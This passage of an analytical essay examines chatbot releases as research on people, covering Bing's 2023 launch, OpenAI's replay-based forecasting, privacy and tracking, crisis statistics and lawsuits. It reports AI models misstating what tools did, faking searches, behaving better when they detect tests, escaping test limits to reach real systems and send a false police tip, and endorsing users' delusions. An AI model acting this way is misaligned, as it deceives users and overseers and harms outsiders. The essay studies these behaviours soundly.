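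Mollen's dissertation is more doubtful about borrowing from research ethics at all. It argues that real-life tests need rules and oversight, but that many existing norms would force researchers to control the setting so tightly that they might not learn what they hoped to. Mollen lays the groundwork for a new code but leaves writing it to later work. The dissertation does propose that the experimental houses admit only temporary residents who have another home to return to. The chatbot equivalent would be a volunteer test group whose members can still use the old version.

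## What tests before release can and cannot find

People who argue for iterative deployment assume that some of a chatbot's faults appear only when the public uses it. If a company could find the same faults in private, it would have less reason to expose anyone to them. Companies have become much better at predicting how a new model will behave, but the most realistic method so far relies on records of conversations with real users.

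### Bing in February 2023

Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, in February 2023. It ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI did not release publicly until March. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) describes the testing. From late summer 2022, Microsoft and OpenAI used red teams (experts who try to make a system misbehave) to explore GPT-4 without safeguards. More red teams then attacked the chatbot itself, and other testers looked for faults without trying to provoke them.

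Microsoft first released the Bing chatbot as a preview to people on a waiting list. After a week, 71 percent of users had given its answers a thumbs-up, according to Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*. But in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or slip into a tone that Microsoft had not intended. Microsoft thought that long sessions confused the model about which question it was answering, and that it tended to copy the user's tone. OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023) reported that researchers and journalists had got the chatbot to become "emotional" and reveal internal information.

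On 17 February Microsoft limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day, counting one question and its reply as a turn. Microsoft said in a later post in its *The new Bing & Edge* series that most people found their answer within five turns and that only about 1 percent of chats had 50 or more messages. Users asked for longer chats, and Microsoft soon raised the limits to six turns per session and 60 per day. The limits did not change the model. They ended most conversations before the fault was likely to appear, including conversations in which nothing would have gone wrong.

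The Bing preview revealed a kind of use that testers had not thought of, before Microsoft opened the chatbot to everyone. Some people chatted for two hours. Microsoft apparently had not expected people to talk to a search engine for so long, and it admitted that it had not fully foreseen them using Bing for "social entertainment". Long conversations themselves can be tested in the lab. Any tester can ask fifteen questions in a row, and by April Microsoft had a system in which one AI played the user and held whole conversations with Bing. The episode therefore supports a narrower claim than Microsoft's conclusion that such a product "can't be done solely in the lab".

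### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI has since developed a method that depends less on testers' imagination. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) calls it Deployment Simulation. The company takes conversations people have had with an existing model and checks how the new model would have replied. It works in five steps:

1. Researchers pick users' messages at random from recent conversations. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it, including the old model's reply.
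2. The candidate model writes a new reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Another model, working from fixed instructions, checks every reply for the kinds already on the list. The share of replies it flags is the forecast for the new model.
5. After the release, the same checker goes through real replies, and the researchers compare the actual rate with the forecast.

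Ordinary safety tests do not measure how often a model will fail with users. A model that fails 5 percent of a set of difficult questions may fail far more or far less often in use, because the questions are not a fair sample of what people ask.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations covered four releases, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and only the "Thinking" versions, which reason in writing before they answer. The team used only conversations from people who let OpenAI train on their data, and removed identifying details automatically. They left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files, so the results may not hold for people who keep their most private questions out of their chat history.

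The checker looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content, encouraging delusions or claiming to have finished a task. The list did not include flattery as such, which OpenAI's checks had failed to stop in April 2025.

The team registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the April forecasts, which nobody could have adjusted to fit the outcomes, but which were made after the release. For the earlier models, the team worked out in retrospect what the method would have predicted.

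### How good the forecasts were

The researchers compared replay with one of OpenAI's existing tests, a collection of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. They first checked how well each predicted whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. In the 13 cases where the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay got the direction right 12 times (92 percent) and the existing test seven times (54 percent).

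The gap was smaller across all 27 cases where the two could be compared. Replay was right in 20 and the existing test in 16. Three of the six large changes that the existing test got wrong concerned extremist content. Every model had a perfect score on those prompts, so the test could only predict no change. Replay avoids this problem because it does not need a new set of difficult prompts each time the old ones become too easy for models.

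A stronger baseline was to assume that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, replay's forecasts were closer than this baseline to the actual rate in 11 of 20 categories, but they were no better overall. Replay did better in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine where it changed less. OpenAI emphasizes the large changes because they matter most to a decision about release. However, a company learns which rates have changed a lot only after release, so it has to decide beforehand whether a forecast of a sharp rise is a real warning or the result of a flaw in the simulation.

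Some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 show both possibilities. The figures are cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating what a tool did or found | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
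| Encouraging unhealthy emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay predicted the tripling of false statements about tools almost exactly, and that forecast would have been valuable before the launch. But it also predicted a slight fall in replies that encourage emotional reliance, which instead became two and a half times as common. Over 100 million similar replies, it would have forecast about 10,600 that encourage emotional reliance, when the actual number would have been about 32,100.

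The worst forecast was for calculator hacking in GPT-5.4, where replay underestimated the frequency by a factor of 21. In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do a sum while acting as if it had searched for information. This began with GPT-5.1 and was the only new kind of misalignment OpenAI knew of in ChatGPT across these releases. The automated audit found it when the researchers later replayed conversations with GPT-5.1, so the method could have caught it before release. That is encouraging, but it is only one fault, and a fairly common one.

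To find the source of the forecast errors, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, so any difference from its real behaviour had to come from the simulation. The simulation explained most of the largest errors, and the team calculated that a perfectly realistic one would have reduced the largest error to a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI says it has fixed the problem it thinks was mainly responsible. Forecasts for later models will show how much the fix helps.

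Williams and colleagues also found that misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between models. Edits to the system prompt while a model is in use may explain part of this, so a company that compares complaints before and after an update can easily blame the wrong change.

### Whether a model recognises a test

A test can mislead if the model recognises it, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behaves better than it would with users. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether records of its own work came from tests or real use. It classified 99 to 100 percent of records from ordinary tests as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of replayed ones. Its reasoning suggested it relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying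 out the chatbot or doing school assignments.

A model that can identify a test when asked may not do so unprompted. The team therefore also examined the reasoning that GPT-5.2 wrote before its answers. In tests of scheming, which check whether a model secretly works against its instructions, the reasoning included references to being tested in about 27 percent of cases. The figure was 0.018 percent in real conversations and 0.007 percent in replays. All these measurements depend on the model writing its reasoning openly, which future models may not do.

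A model can behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. According to Upstox, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 generally complied better with safety expectations in that situation, an effect the company called "moderate". Anthropic did not think this had kept it from finding important problems, partly because it had also looked inside the model and observed it in pilot deployments. That defence relies on some real use before the full release, though a pilot can be small.

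Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because they act on files, websites and other systems that have changed since the original conversation. Letting an untested model act on the live versions could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. OpenAI instead has another model simulate those systems' responses. It tried this on about 120,000 tasks its staff had given to coding agents. A judge model saw pairs of records, one real and one simulated, and at first mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6 percent of the time. After the team gave the simulator more information, such as the code as it stood at the time, the rate rose to 49.5 percent, about what guessing would produce.

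This approach suits coding agents because much of their work is running programs, and the simulator can run many of them on a copy of the code. But to test an agent that negotiates with a landlord, the simulator would have to invent the landlord's responses.

### Whether outsiders can run the same test

OpenAI does not share its users' conversations, so nobody else can replay them. Two of its researchers tested a public substitute called WildChat, a set of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024 (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*). WildChat's users got free access to ChatGPT after explicitly agreeing that others could publish their chats without their names.

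Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 WildChat conversations with five OpenAI models and compared the results with the rates in real use. The data was fairly informative, though they had expected little from it because it was old. In the replays, calculator hacking appeared in GPT-5.1 at about the same rate as in real use. For three models that both studies covered, Williams and colleagues calculated that forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent data. Forecasts from WildChat also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

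With WildChat, errors were about 37 times larger for faults involving tools and long tasks than for the other categories. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3 percent were only a greeting. An outside tester using these conversations would probably have missed Bing's trouble with long conversations.

The researchers also ran 15 models from four companies on 10,000 of the prompts and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. Anthropic researchers had assessed 11 of these models using invented conversations designed to bring out serious misbehaviour, and the two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs of models. Sheahan and Carroll do not know whether this is because ordinary conversations reveal something about how models behave when the stakes are high, or because both rankings mainly measure common faults such as making things up. They also acknowledge that an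 OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. A second judge gave almost the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

An outside laboratory with access to the model could check a company's claims about ordinary chatbot behaviour at modest cost. To find out how far to trust the results, it would still need them compared with data on real use, which only the company has.

### What a replay leaves out

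A test that replays a conversation ends with the new model's reply, which no user reads. It can show that a model encourages emotional reliance in 32 of every 100,000 replies, but not whether anyone came to rely on the model, slept less or stopped seeing friends. OpenAI found that simulating several turns instead of one did not meaningfully improve its forecasts. That supports using the simpler method to count bad replies, but it is little evidence of what happens to a person over several weeks.

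The old model's manner also shaped the earlier part of each replayed conversation. A warmer model might lead people to share things they would never have told its predecessor, and the sample would not include those conversations. In the change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, this mattered less than the flaws in the simulation, but the two models were similar products. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do. A company adding memory, a voice or the ability to spend money has few old conversations that show how people will use the new feature.

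Tests can also miss rare failures. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything that happens less often than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million replies has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a million replays. If ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users each received ten replies a week, that failure would occur about 1,200 times a week. Red teams may still find it by looking for it directly, if they suspect it exists.

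Replaying past conversations also cannot replace earlier releases, because those releases produced the conversations. Microsoft could not have replayed conversations with a Bing chatbot before one existed. Defenders of iterative deployment are therefore partly right, since people's use of one model does help a company test the next. But the company needs far fewer users for this than it usually releases a model to. About 200,000 conversations per model were enough for OpenAI's studies of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. WildChat shows that volunteers will provide conversations on that scale, but they may be less willing to share the sensitive ones that matter most.

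### Tests that reach the public

A model with internet access can affect strangers even during private testing, which has usually seemed the safe alternative to release. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described cases in which Claude had submitted sensitive forms and got around restrictions on real websites when it should not have. Some of these websites were run by US government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact", and it notified the agencies.

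In one case, on 18 July, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was making up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. On a page about an unsolved murder, it used a form to tell Philadelphia police that it might have information. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model not to log in, make purchases or enter personal data, but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

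Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic contacted them in October. The police found the tip marked as spam in the website's records and confirmed that it had never reached them. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The spam filter seems to have prevented any harm to the investigation, but Anthropic could not have counted on that when it set up the test.

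More serious cases had come to light earlier. In July, Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had reached real systems during safety tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, after a mistake left a supposedly closed test connected to the internet. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

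These tests affected far fewer people than a mass release does, but those people had no way of knowing a test was under way. An ethics board that reviewed only releases would have missed all these cases.

Anthropic responded by changing how it trains its models and by switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Without that access, a model under test cannot send anyone a false tip. The test is also less like real use, and the model may more easily recognise that it is being tested.

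## What companies record after release, and who can see it

A company can replay old conversations to learn how a new model would have answered, but it has to observe the model in use to learn what people do with the answers. Seven kinds of records help it do this.

| Record | What the company can learn | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings (thumbs up or down) | Which answers people liked | Harm that people enjoy, and the opinions of everyone who never rates |
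| Side-by-side choices | Which of two answers people prefer | Whether the preferred answer was true or good for them |
| Return rates | Whether people keep using the chatbot | Why they come back |
| Conversation logs | What people asked and how the model answered | What people did next |
| Automated flags | Roughly how often a known problem occurs | Problems nobody has told the software to look for |
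| Memory entries | What the chatbot has stored about someone over many chats | Whether the person wanted it stored |
| User reports | Details of a failure somebody noticed | Failures that users don't notice or don't mind |

All seven types of record describe what happens in the app, so the company learns what people did afterwards only if they come back and mention it. The records are most useful when the company also knows which version of the model each person used.

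### Training, opting out and retention

A company's terms partly determine what it can keep and therefore study. OpenAI may train on chats from personal accounts unless the user opts out, and opting out applies only to new chats, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic requires users to choose whether to allow training on their chats. Its *Updates to our consumer terms* (2025) gave existing users until 8 October 2025 to decide, after which they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. Google trains on Gemini chats by default but lets people turn this off with a setting called Keep Activity, according to Terms.Law (2026), an automated assessment of its terms.

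| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on personal chats | Yes, unless the user opts out | If the user allows it | Yes, unless the user turns off Keep Activity |
| When the user deletes a chat | OpenAI erases it within 30 days, with exceptions for security, legal reasons and chats it has already separated from the account | Anthropic erases it within 30 days, with exceptions for legal reasons and rule-breaking | Google keeps any chat that human reviewers have seen for up to three years |
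| More private option | Temporary chats, which OpenAI may keep for 30 days | Incognito chats, which Anthropic does not use to improve Claude | Keep Activity off, which still leaves chats on Google's systems for 72 hours |

The three-year and 72-hour limits come from terms Google published in March 2025 (Google, 2025), and Terms.Law found the same limits in June 2026. Google (2026) says that when users turn off Keep Activity, it still uses their chats to protect its users and the public, with help from human reviewers.

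Anthropic's longest retention periods apply to certain data. If a user allows training on their chats, the company may keep them for up to five years with identifying details removed, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. If an automated check flags a chat for breaking the rules, Anthropic keeps the chat for up to two years and the check's scores for up to seven.

When a user who has opted out of training gives ChatGPT a thumbs-down, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training* also lists thumbs feedback among the material the company may train on, and Anthropic keeps that feedback for five years. A person who objects to one bad sentence in a long conversation about an illness may therefore make the whole conversation available for training.

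Advertising gives companies another reason to use chats. *Tracking Conversations* (Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report from October 2025 that Meta planned to sell targeted advertisements based on people's conversations with its AI. Google said it was not using Gemini chats to show advertisements at the time, according to Terms.Law. OpenAI says it does not share ChatGPT conversations with advertisers.

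### How Clio analyses chats that nobody reads

No team could read a million conversations, and most users would not want it to. Anthropic's tool Clio has language models do the reading and gives researchers only totals and summaries. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used it to look for conversations in which Claude might weaken people's grip on their own lives. Their analysis had five steps:

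1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, set aside conversations that had nothing to do with the question, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious aims.
2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each remaining conversation on written scales from "none" to "severe".
3. The larger model wrote a short description of how the user and the chatbot had behaved.
4. Software turned each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions got similar numbers, and sorted them into groups.
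5. A language model summarised each group, using illustrative phrases instead of exact quotations.

The sorting method in step 4 is called k-means. The software starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each description to the nearest one, moves every centre to the average of its group, and repeats this until the groups settle. It is trying to make this sum small:

Σ ‖xᵢ − cᵢ‖²

Here xᵢ is the list of numbers for description i, and cᵢ is the centre of its group. A researcher might then read that one group consists of users who asked for the exact wording of every message to a romantic partner, but would not see any of those messages.

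Clio protects users from curious employees, but Anthropic still stores the conversations and its models process them. Researchers who see only summaries also have trouble telling when a summary is wrong. During development, Sharma and colleagues noticed that some summaries did not accurately reflect the conversations.

With this method, no person reads most users' conversations, but a person did read some to check the ratings. To do this, one person rated 50 conversations that users had submitted as feedback, each on seven scales. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same rating in 74 percent of cases and came within one level in 96 percent.

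### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince this person that the forest is worthless scrubland, or press them into putting the economy above nature when they otherwise would not. It might also write a public comment for them that misstates their views.

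A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. A chatbot that confirms a user's delusion has severe potential to distort beliefs, whether or not the user believes it. They counted actual distortion only when the conversation showed signs of it, such as regret or an action based on a false belief.

They analysed about 1.5 million randomly chosen Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025.

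| Finding | Share of conversations | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% | 0.072% to 0.081% |
| Signs of actually distorted beliefs | 0.048% | 0.045% to 0.052% |
| Signs of actually distorted actions | 0.018% | 0.016% to 0.021% |

The first interval is calculated from the rate and the sample size, and the other two come from Sharma and colleagues. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer than severe potential to distort beliefs, but each occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. About one in 300 conversations involved a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis. At these rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs and 300,000 with severely vulnerable users.

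The intervals are narrow because the sample is huge, but they account only for chance in choosing the conversations, not for mistakes by the model that rated them. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, this would add 0.05 percentage points to the rate, and a check of 50 conversations would almost certainly not reveal it. Other errors lower the rates. In a separate test, the small model in step 1 discarded about 12 percent of the conversations that had moderate or severe signs, and people who regret taking advice may never return to say so. The order of magnitude is more trustworthy than the decimals, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

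The rate also varies widely by subject. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1 percent of those on software development, which made up about 40 percent of use. If more programmers joined, the overall rate would fall even if the risk within each subject stayed the same.

In the worst conversations, Claude used words such as "CONFIRMED" to endorse users' beliefs that relatives or intelligence agencies were stalking them. Some users cut off relationships or prepared public announcements as a result. Others sent a partner or relative a message Claude had written and immediately regretted it because, as one put it, "it wasn't me".

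### What the ratings showed

Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment had a higher share of thumbs-up than average, whether the potential concerned beliefs, value judgements or actions. Users who showed signs of having adopted false beliefs also gave above-average ratings. Ratings fell well below average only when there were signs that value judgements or actions had gone wrong, probably because those signs often include regret.

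Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful answer. But a company that looked only at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would have missed most of these cases, and might have mistaken them for successes.

The researchers then tested whether training would reward such answers. They used a preference model, which predicts which answers people will prefer and can supply a reward signal. For 360 invented prompts designed to bring out disempowering answers, they had Claude write up to 32 answers each and kept the one that the preference model scored highest. Choosing from more answers barely changed how common disempowering ones were. The preference model therefore neither strongly favoured nor strongly penalised them, even though Anthropic had trained it to favour honest and harmless answers as well as helpful ones.

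Disempowerment potential in the rated conversations also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The new models may have contributed, but people may also have started confiding more in chatbots, or different people may have started leaving ratings. The overall rise was gradual, which suggests that the release was not the only cause. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these explanations because they had no comparison group on the old models.

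The researchers used rated conversations for this comparison because Anthropic doesn't keep ordinary ones long enough. This limit protects users, but it meant the researchers had a year of data only on people who chose to rate their conversations.

### Counting people in crisis

OpenAI has published estimates of how many of its users may be in serious trouble. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), an announcement mainly about retraining the model, gives three:

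| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The last column is based on ChatGPT's weekly user count that autumn. Adding up its figures could count some people more than once, because one person can show several signs. For suicide, the percentage of users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the percentage of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts in general. None of the estimates shows whether ChatGPT caused the distress, since people in crisis also turn to it for help.

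OpenAI called these initial estimates and warned that they might change materially as its methods improved. The announcement does not give the detector's error rates, which matter enormously for something so rare. Suppose that a detector finds 90 percent of the users who really show signs of psychosis or mania (its sensitivity) and correctly passes over 99 percent of those who don't (its specificity). Both percentages are invented. Among 800 million users, with a true rate of 0.07 percent, the detector would flag:

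- 800 million × 0.0007 × 0.90 = 504,000 people who show the signs
- 800 million × 0.9993 × 0.01 ≈ 8 million people who don't

Only about 6 percent of the flags would be right, and the detector would still miss 56,000 people. The detector would need a specificity of about 99.94 percent for half its flags to be right. OpenAI makes the same general point in a footnote, comparing the problem to testing for a rare disease.

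The false flags also distort the count. This detector would flag 1.062 percent of users, about 15 times the true share. A company that knows its detector's error rates can correct for this:

true share = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

With the figures above, the estimated true share is (1.062% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), or 0.07 percent. If the false-positive rate is really 0.95 percent, the same flags imply a true share of about 0.13 percent, so an error of 0.05 percentage points nearly doubles the estimate. A published rate of 0.07 percent is therefore hard to interpret without the error rates behind it.

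A second check on the flagged users would raise the share of correct flags to 85 percent if it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently. About 454,000 correct flags and 80,000 false ones would remain. Real checks are unlikely to be so independent, because both could wrongly flag a novelist who writes dialogue for a delusional character.

How much the false flags matter depends on what the company does with them. Showing eight million people an unnecessary helpline number does little harm. If a human reviewer spent five minutes on each of the 8.5 million flagged users, the company would need about 17,700 full-time reviewers, and they would mostly be reading the private conversations of people who showed no such signs.

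### Watching over people and watching them

A company can find some of the most important harms only by intruding further on its users. Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately to protect privacy, so they could not see whether anyone came to depend on Claude over several months. To see that, Anthropic would have to link each person's conversations and keep them for longer. A company could ask volunteers to agree to this. Similarly, a company that keeps its promise not to study private chats will know least about some of its most vulnerable users.

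Companies also collect data for reasons other than safety. Chatbot websites, like online shops, often contain trackers, software that reports visitors' behaviour to another company for advertising or analysis. In spring 2026, Jazlan and colleagues typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 popular chatbots and recorded what their browser sent. Seventeen of the sites shared some information with at least one outside company. Three of them, Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn, sent readable text from both the question and the answer to Microsoft Clarity, which lets website owners replay a visitor's session. Seven of the chatbots offered private chats, in which Jazlan and colleagues saw no conversation text or user identity going to outside companies.

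In May 2026, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues tested 42 chatbot sites, including some for health, law and education (*Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026). Trackers received conversation titles on 21 sites and the user's exact words on nine. On 15 sites, a single company received both the conversation and the user's email address (sometimes scrambled), so it may have been able to connect the two.

The cause was often an ordinary design choice. Many chatbots automatically title each conversation based on the user's question and use that as the web page's title, which trackers routinely read. An online shop's page title might be "Men's Running Shoes", but a chatbot's might describe an illness or somebody's immigration status. Bekos and colleagues think many companies installed standard tools without considering this difference.

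ChatGPT, one of the 21 sites, sent chat titles to Meta and a form of the user's email address to Google, but OpenAI removed the trackers during the study. The website of xAI's Grok also stopped sending titles, and TheLawGPT fixed its site after the researchers reported the problem. The researchers tested free accounts from one place in the United States and accepted all cookies, so people who live elsewhere or refuse cookies may have been less exposed.

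Meta AI and Gemini contacted no outside companies in Jazlan and colleagues' test. This is only partly reassuring, because Meta and Google themselves run two of the largest advertising businesses. Google's analytics service, for instance, received the titles of Gemini chats.

### What ChatGPT remembers

Memory entries are short notes that a chatbot keeps about a user and draws on in later conversations. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 entries from 80 ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States. ChatGPT made 96 percent of the entries without the user asking it to remember or forget something. According to OpenAI's documentation, ChatGPT may save useful information this way, but is trained not to store sensitive details, such as health information, unless the user asks. Even so, 35 percent of the participants had health information in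 their entries.

*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) found much the same among 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, where more than 95 percent of entries were automatic. Both teams searched for words such as "remember" in the message before each entry, so they may have missed requests in unusual wording, but hardly enough to change the result. Zaman and Hoque also found personal health data, including diet, exercise and sleep as well as illness, in 21 percent of the conversations. About 4 percent of conversations posed a high or extreme privacy risk, for example because they linked a stigmatised condition to a name or place.

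Memory can also turn a passing remark into a lasting description of a person. Zaman and Hoque describe how ChatGPT did this with temporary symptoms. Memory also makes a release harder to study, because two people using the same model with different stored memories are not using quite the same product.

### What outsiders can check

Outside researchers can monitor the data a chatbot's website sends from their own browsers, as in the tracker studies. They can also ask users to donate their chat histories. European data protection law entitles people to a copy of their personal data, and ChatGPT users can download theirs. According to Dash and colleagues, the files include every conversation, the model that answered, and the ratings the user gave. Sharma and colleagues have published their scales and instructions, so other teams can apply them to donated chats.

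Donations can reveal fairly common problems. Zaman and Hoque's 179,057 donated conversations would contain about 136 cases of severe potential to distort beliefs if such cases were as common there as in Claude's conversations, which is enough to learn something about the pattern. But at OpenAI's rate of 0.07 percent, on average fewer than one of the 1,057 donors would show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Researchers also have to recruit donors who are willing to share their chats, and someone in the middle of a breakdown is unlikely to be among them.

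Some records stay almost entirely with the company. Outsiders cannot calculate user return rates, count all the complaints, or find out how often a safety detector is wrong. They may notice that an A/B test is running without learning its purpose or result. On Character.AI, a site where people talk to invented characters, Jazlan and colleagues saw the browser send a testing service a user's experiment assignment and email address.

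A company could publish much of the missing information without revealing anyone's conversations. To let others judge its estimate of 0.07 percent, OpenAI would need to publish how many chats clinicians had checked, how often the detector agreed with them, and how often the clinicians agreed with one another. It has already reported that clinicians agreed with one another 71 to 77 percent of the time on a related task, judging whether ChatGPT's answers in such conversations were desirable.

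## What is known about harm to users

A company's records can show how many people in crisis use its chatbot, but not how many of those crises the chatbot caused. The case for treating a release as research on people depends heavily on how many it caused. Ordinary product rules may be enough for a new version that does almost no harm, but if a version pushes thousands of people into a crisis, it is hard to defend releasing it without the consent and independent review that a far smaller medical study would need. So far, randomised trials have found small effects on the social lives of ordinary users. Journalists and lawyers have collected much more serious cases, but nobody outside the companies can tell how common those are or how many would have happened anyway.

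### Case reports and lawsuits

In 2025 the New York Times counted nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Doctors often first learn of a drug's rare side effects from reports of this kind, but such reports are much less useful for estimating how often a problem occurs. Suppose one adult in 5,000 has a first psychotic episode each year, regardless of chatbot use. Among 800 million users, that would be 160,000 people a year, many of whom would be using ChatGPT when they fell ill. The reported cases could therefore all be coincidences, or they could be a small fraction of the real number, since most crises never come to a journalist's attention.

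Lawsuits describe fewer people in more detail. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in spring 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes the suit as the first of its kind against the company. His parents allege that ChatGPT isolated him from the people close to him and coached him towards suicide. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company told the court that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he told it he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it.

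Even if OpenAI is right on both points, they do not settle whether the chatbot caused his death. A bad answer can harm someone who was already at risk, and a chatbot that recommends help 100 times can undermine that advice in its other messages. Causation depends on whether he would have lived if the chatbot had responded differently, which no transcript can show.

In February 2026 a judge grouped the Raine case with 11 others so that one court could handle them together (San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026)). The lawyers who asked for this, who represented seven of the plaintiffs or families, alleged that ChatGPT fostered dependence by storing intimate details, imitating human empathy, flattering users and always being available. They also argued that their cases involved the same version of ChatGPT. How strongly this implicates that version depends on how many people used it.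 If it was the default, hundreds of millions did, and most crises among ChatGPT users at the time would have involved it whether or not it caused them.

The group of lawsuits against OpenAI had grown to 33 by 1 December 2026, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One comes from a father in Lebanon whose 15-year-old son died in April. He alleges that ChatGPT drew his son into dark philosophical discussions and did not end the conversation when the boy mentioned suicidal thoughts.

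These claims remain allegations. The families were still fighting OpenAI in court at the start of December (KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*), and the two sides disagree even about whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers only in August (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026)). In a separate case, over a man who killed his mother and then himself, a federal judge refused in April to pause the proceedings to wait for the state courts, but did not decide whether ChatGPT was responsible (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)).

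Eight US states also sued OpenAI in October 2026, following Florida in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims. The states' examples of harm include dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions and failure to discourage suicide. The eight states share lawyers, and long passages of their complaints are identical, so as evidence the complaints amount to one set of allegations.

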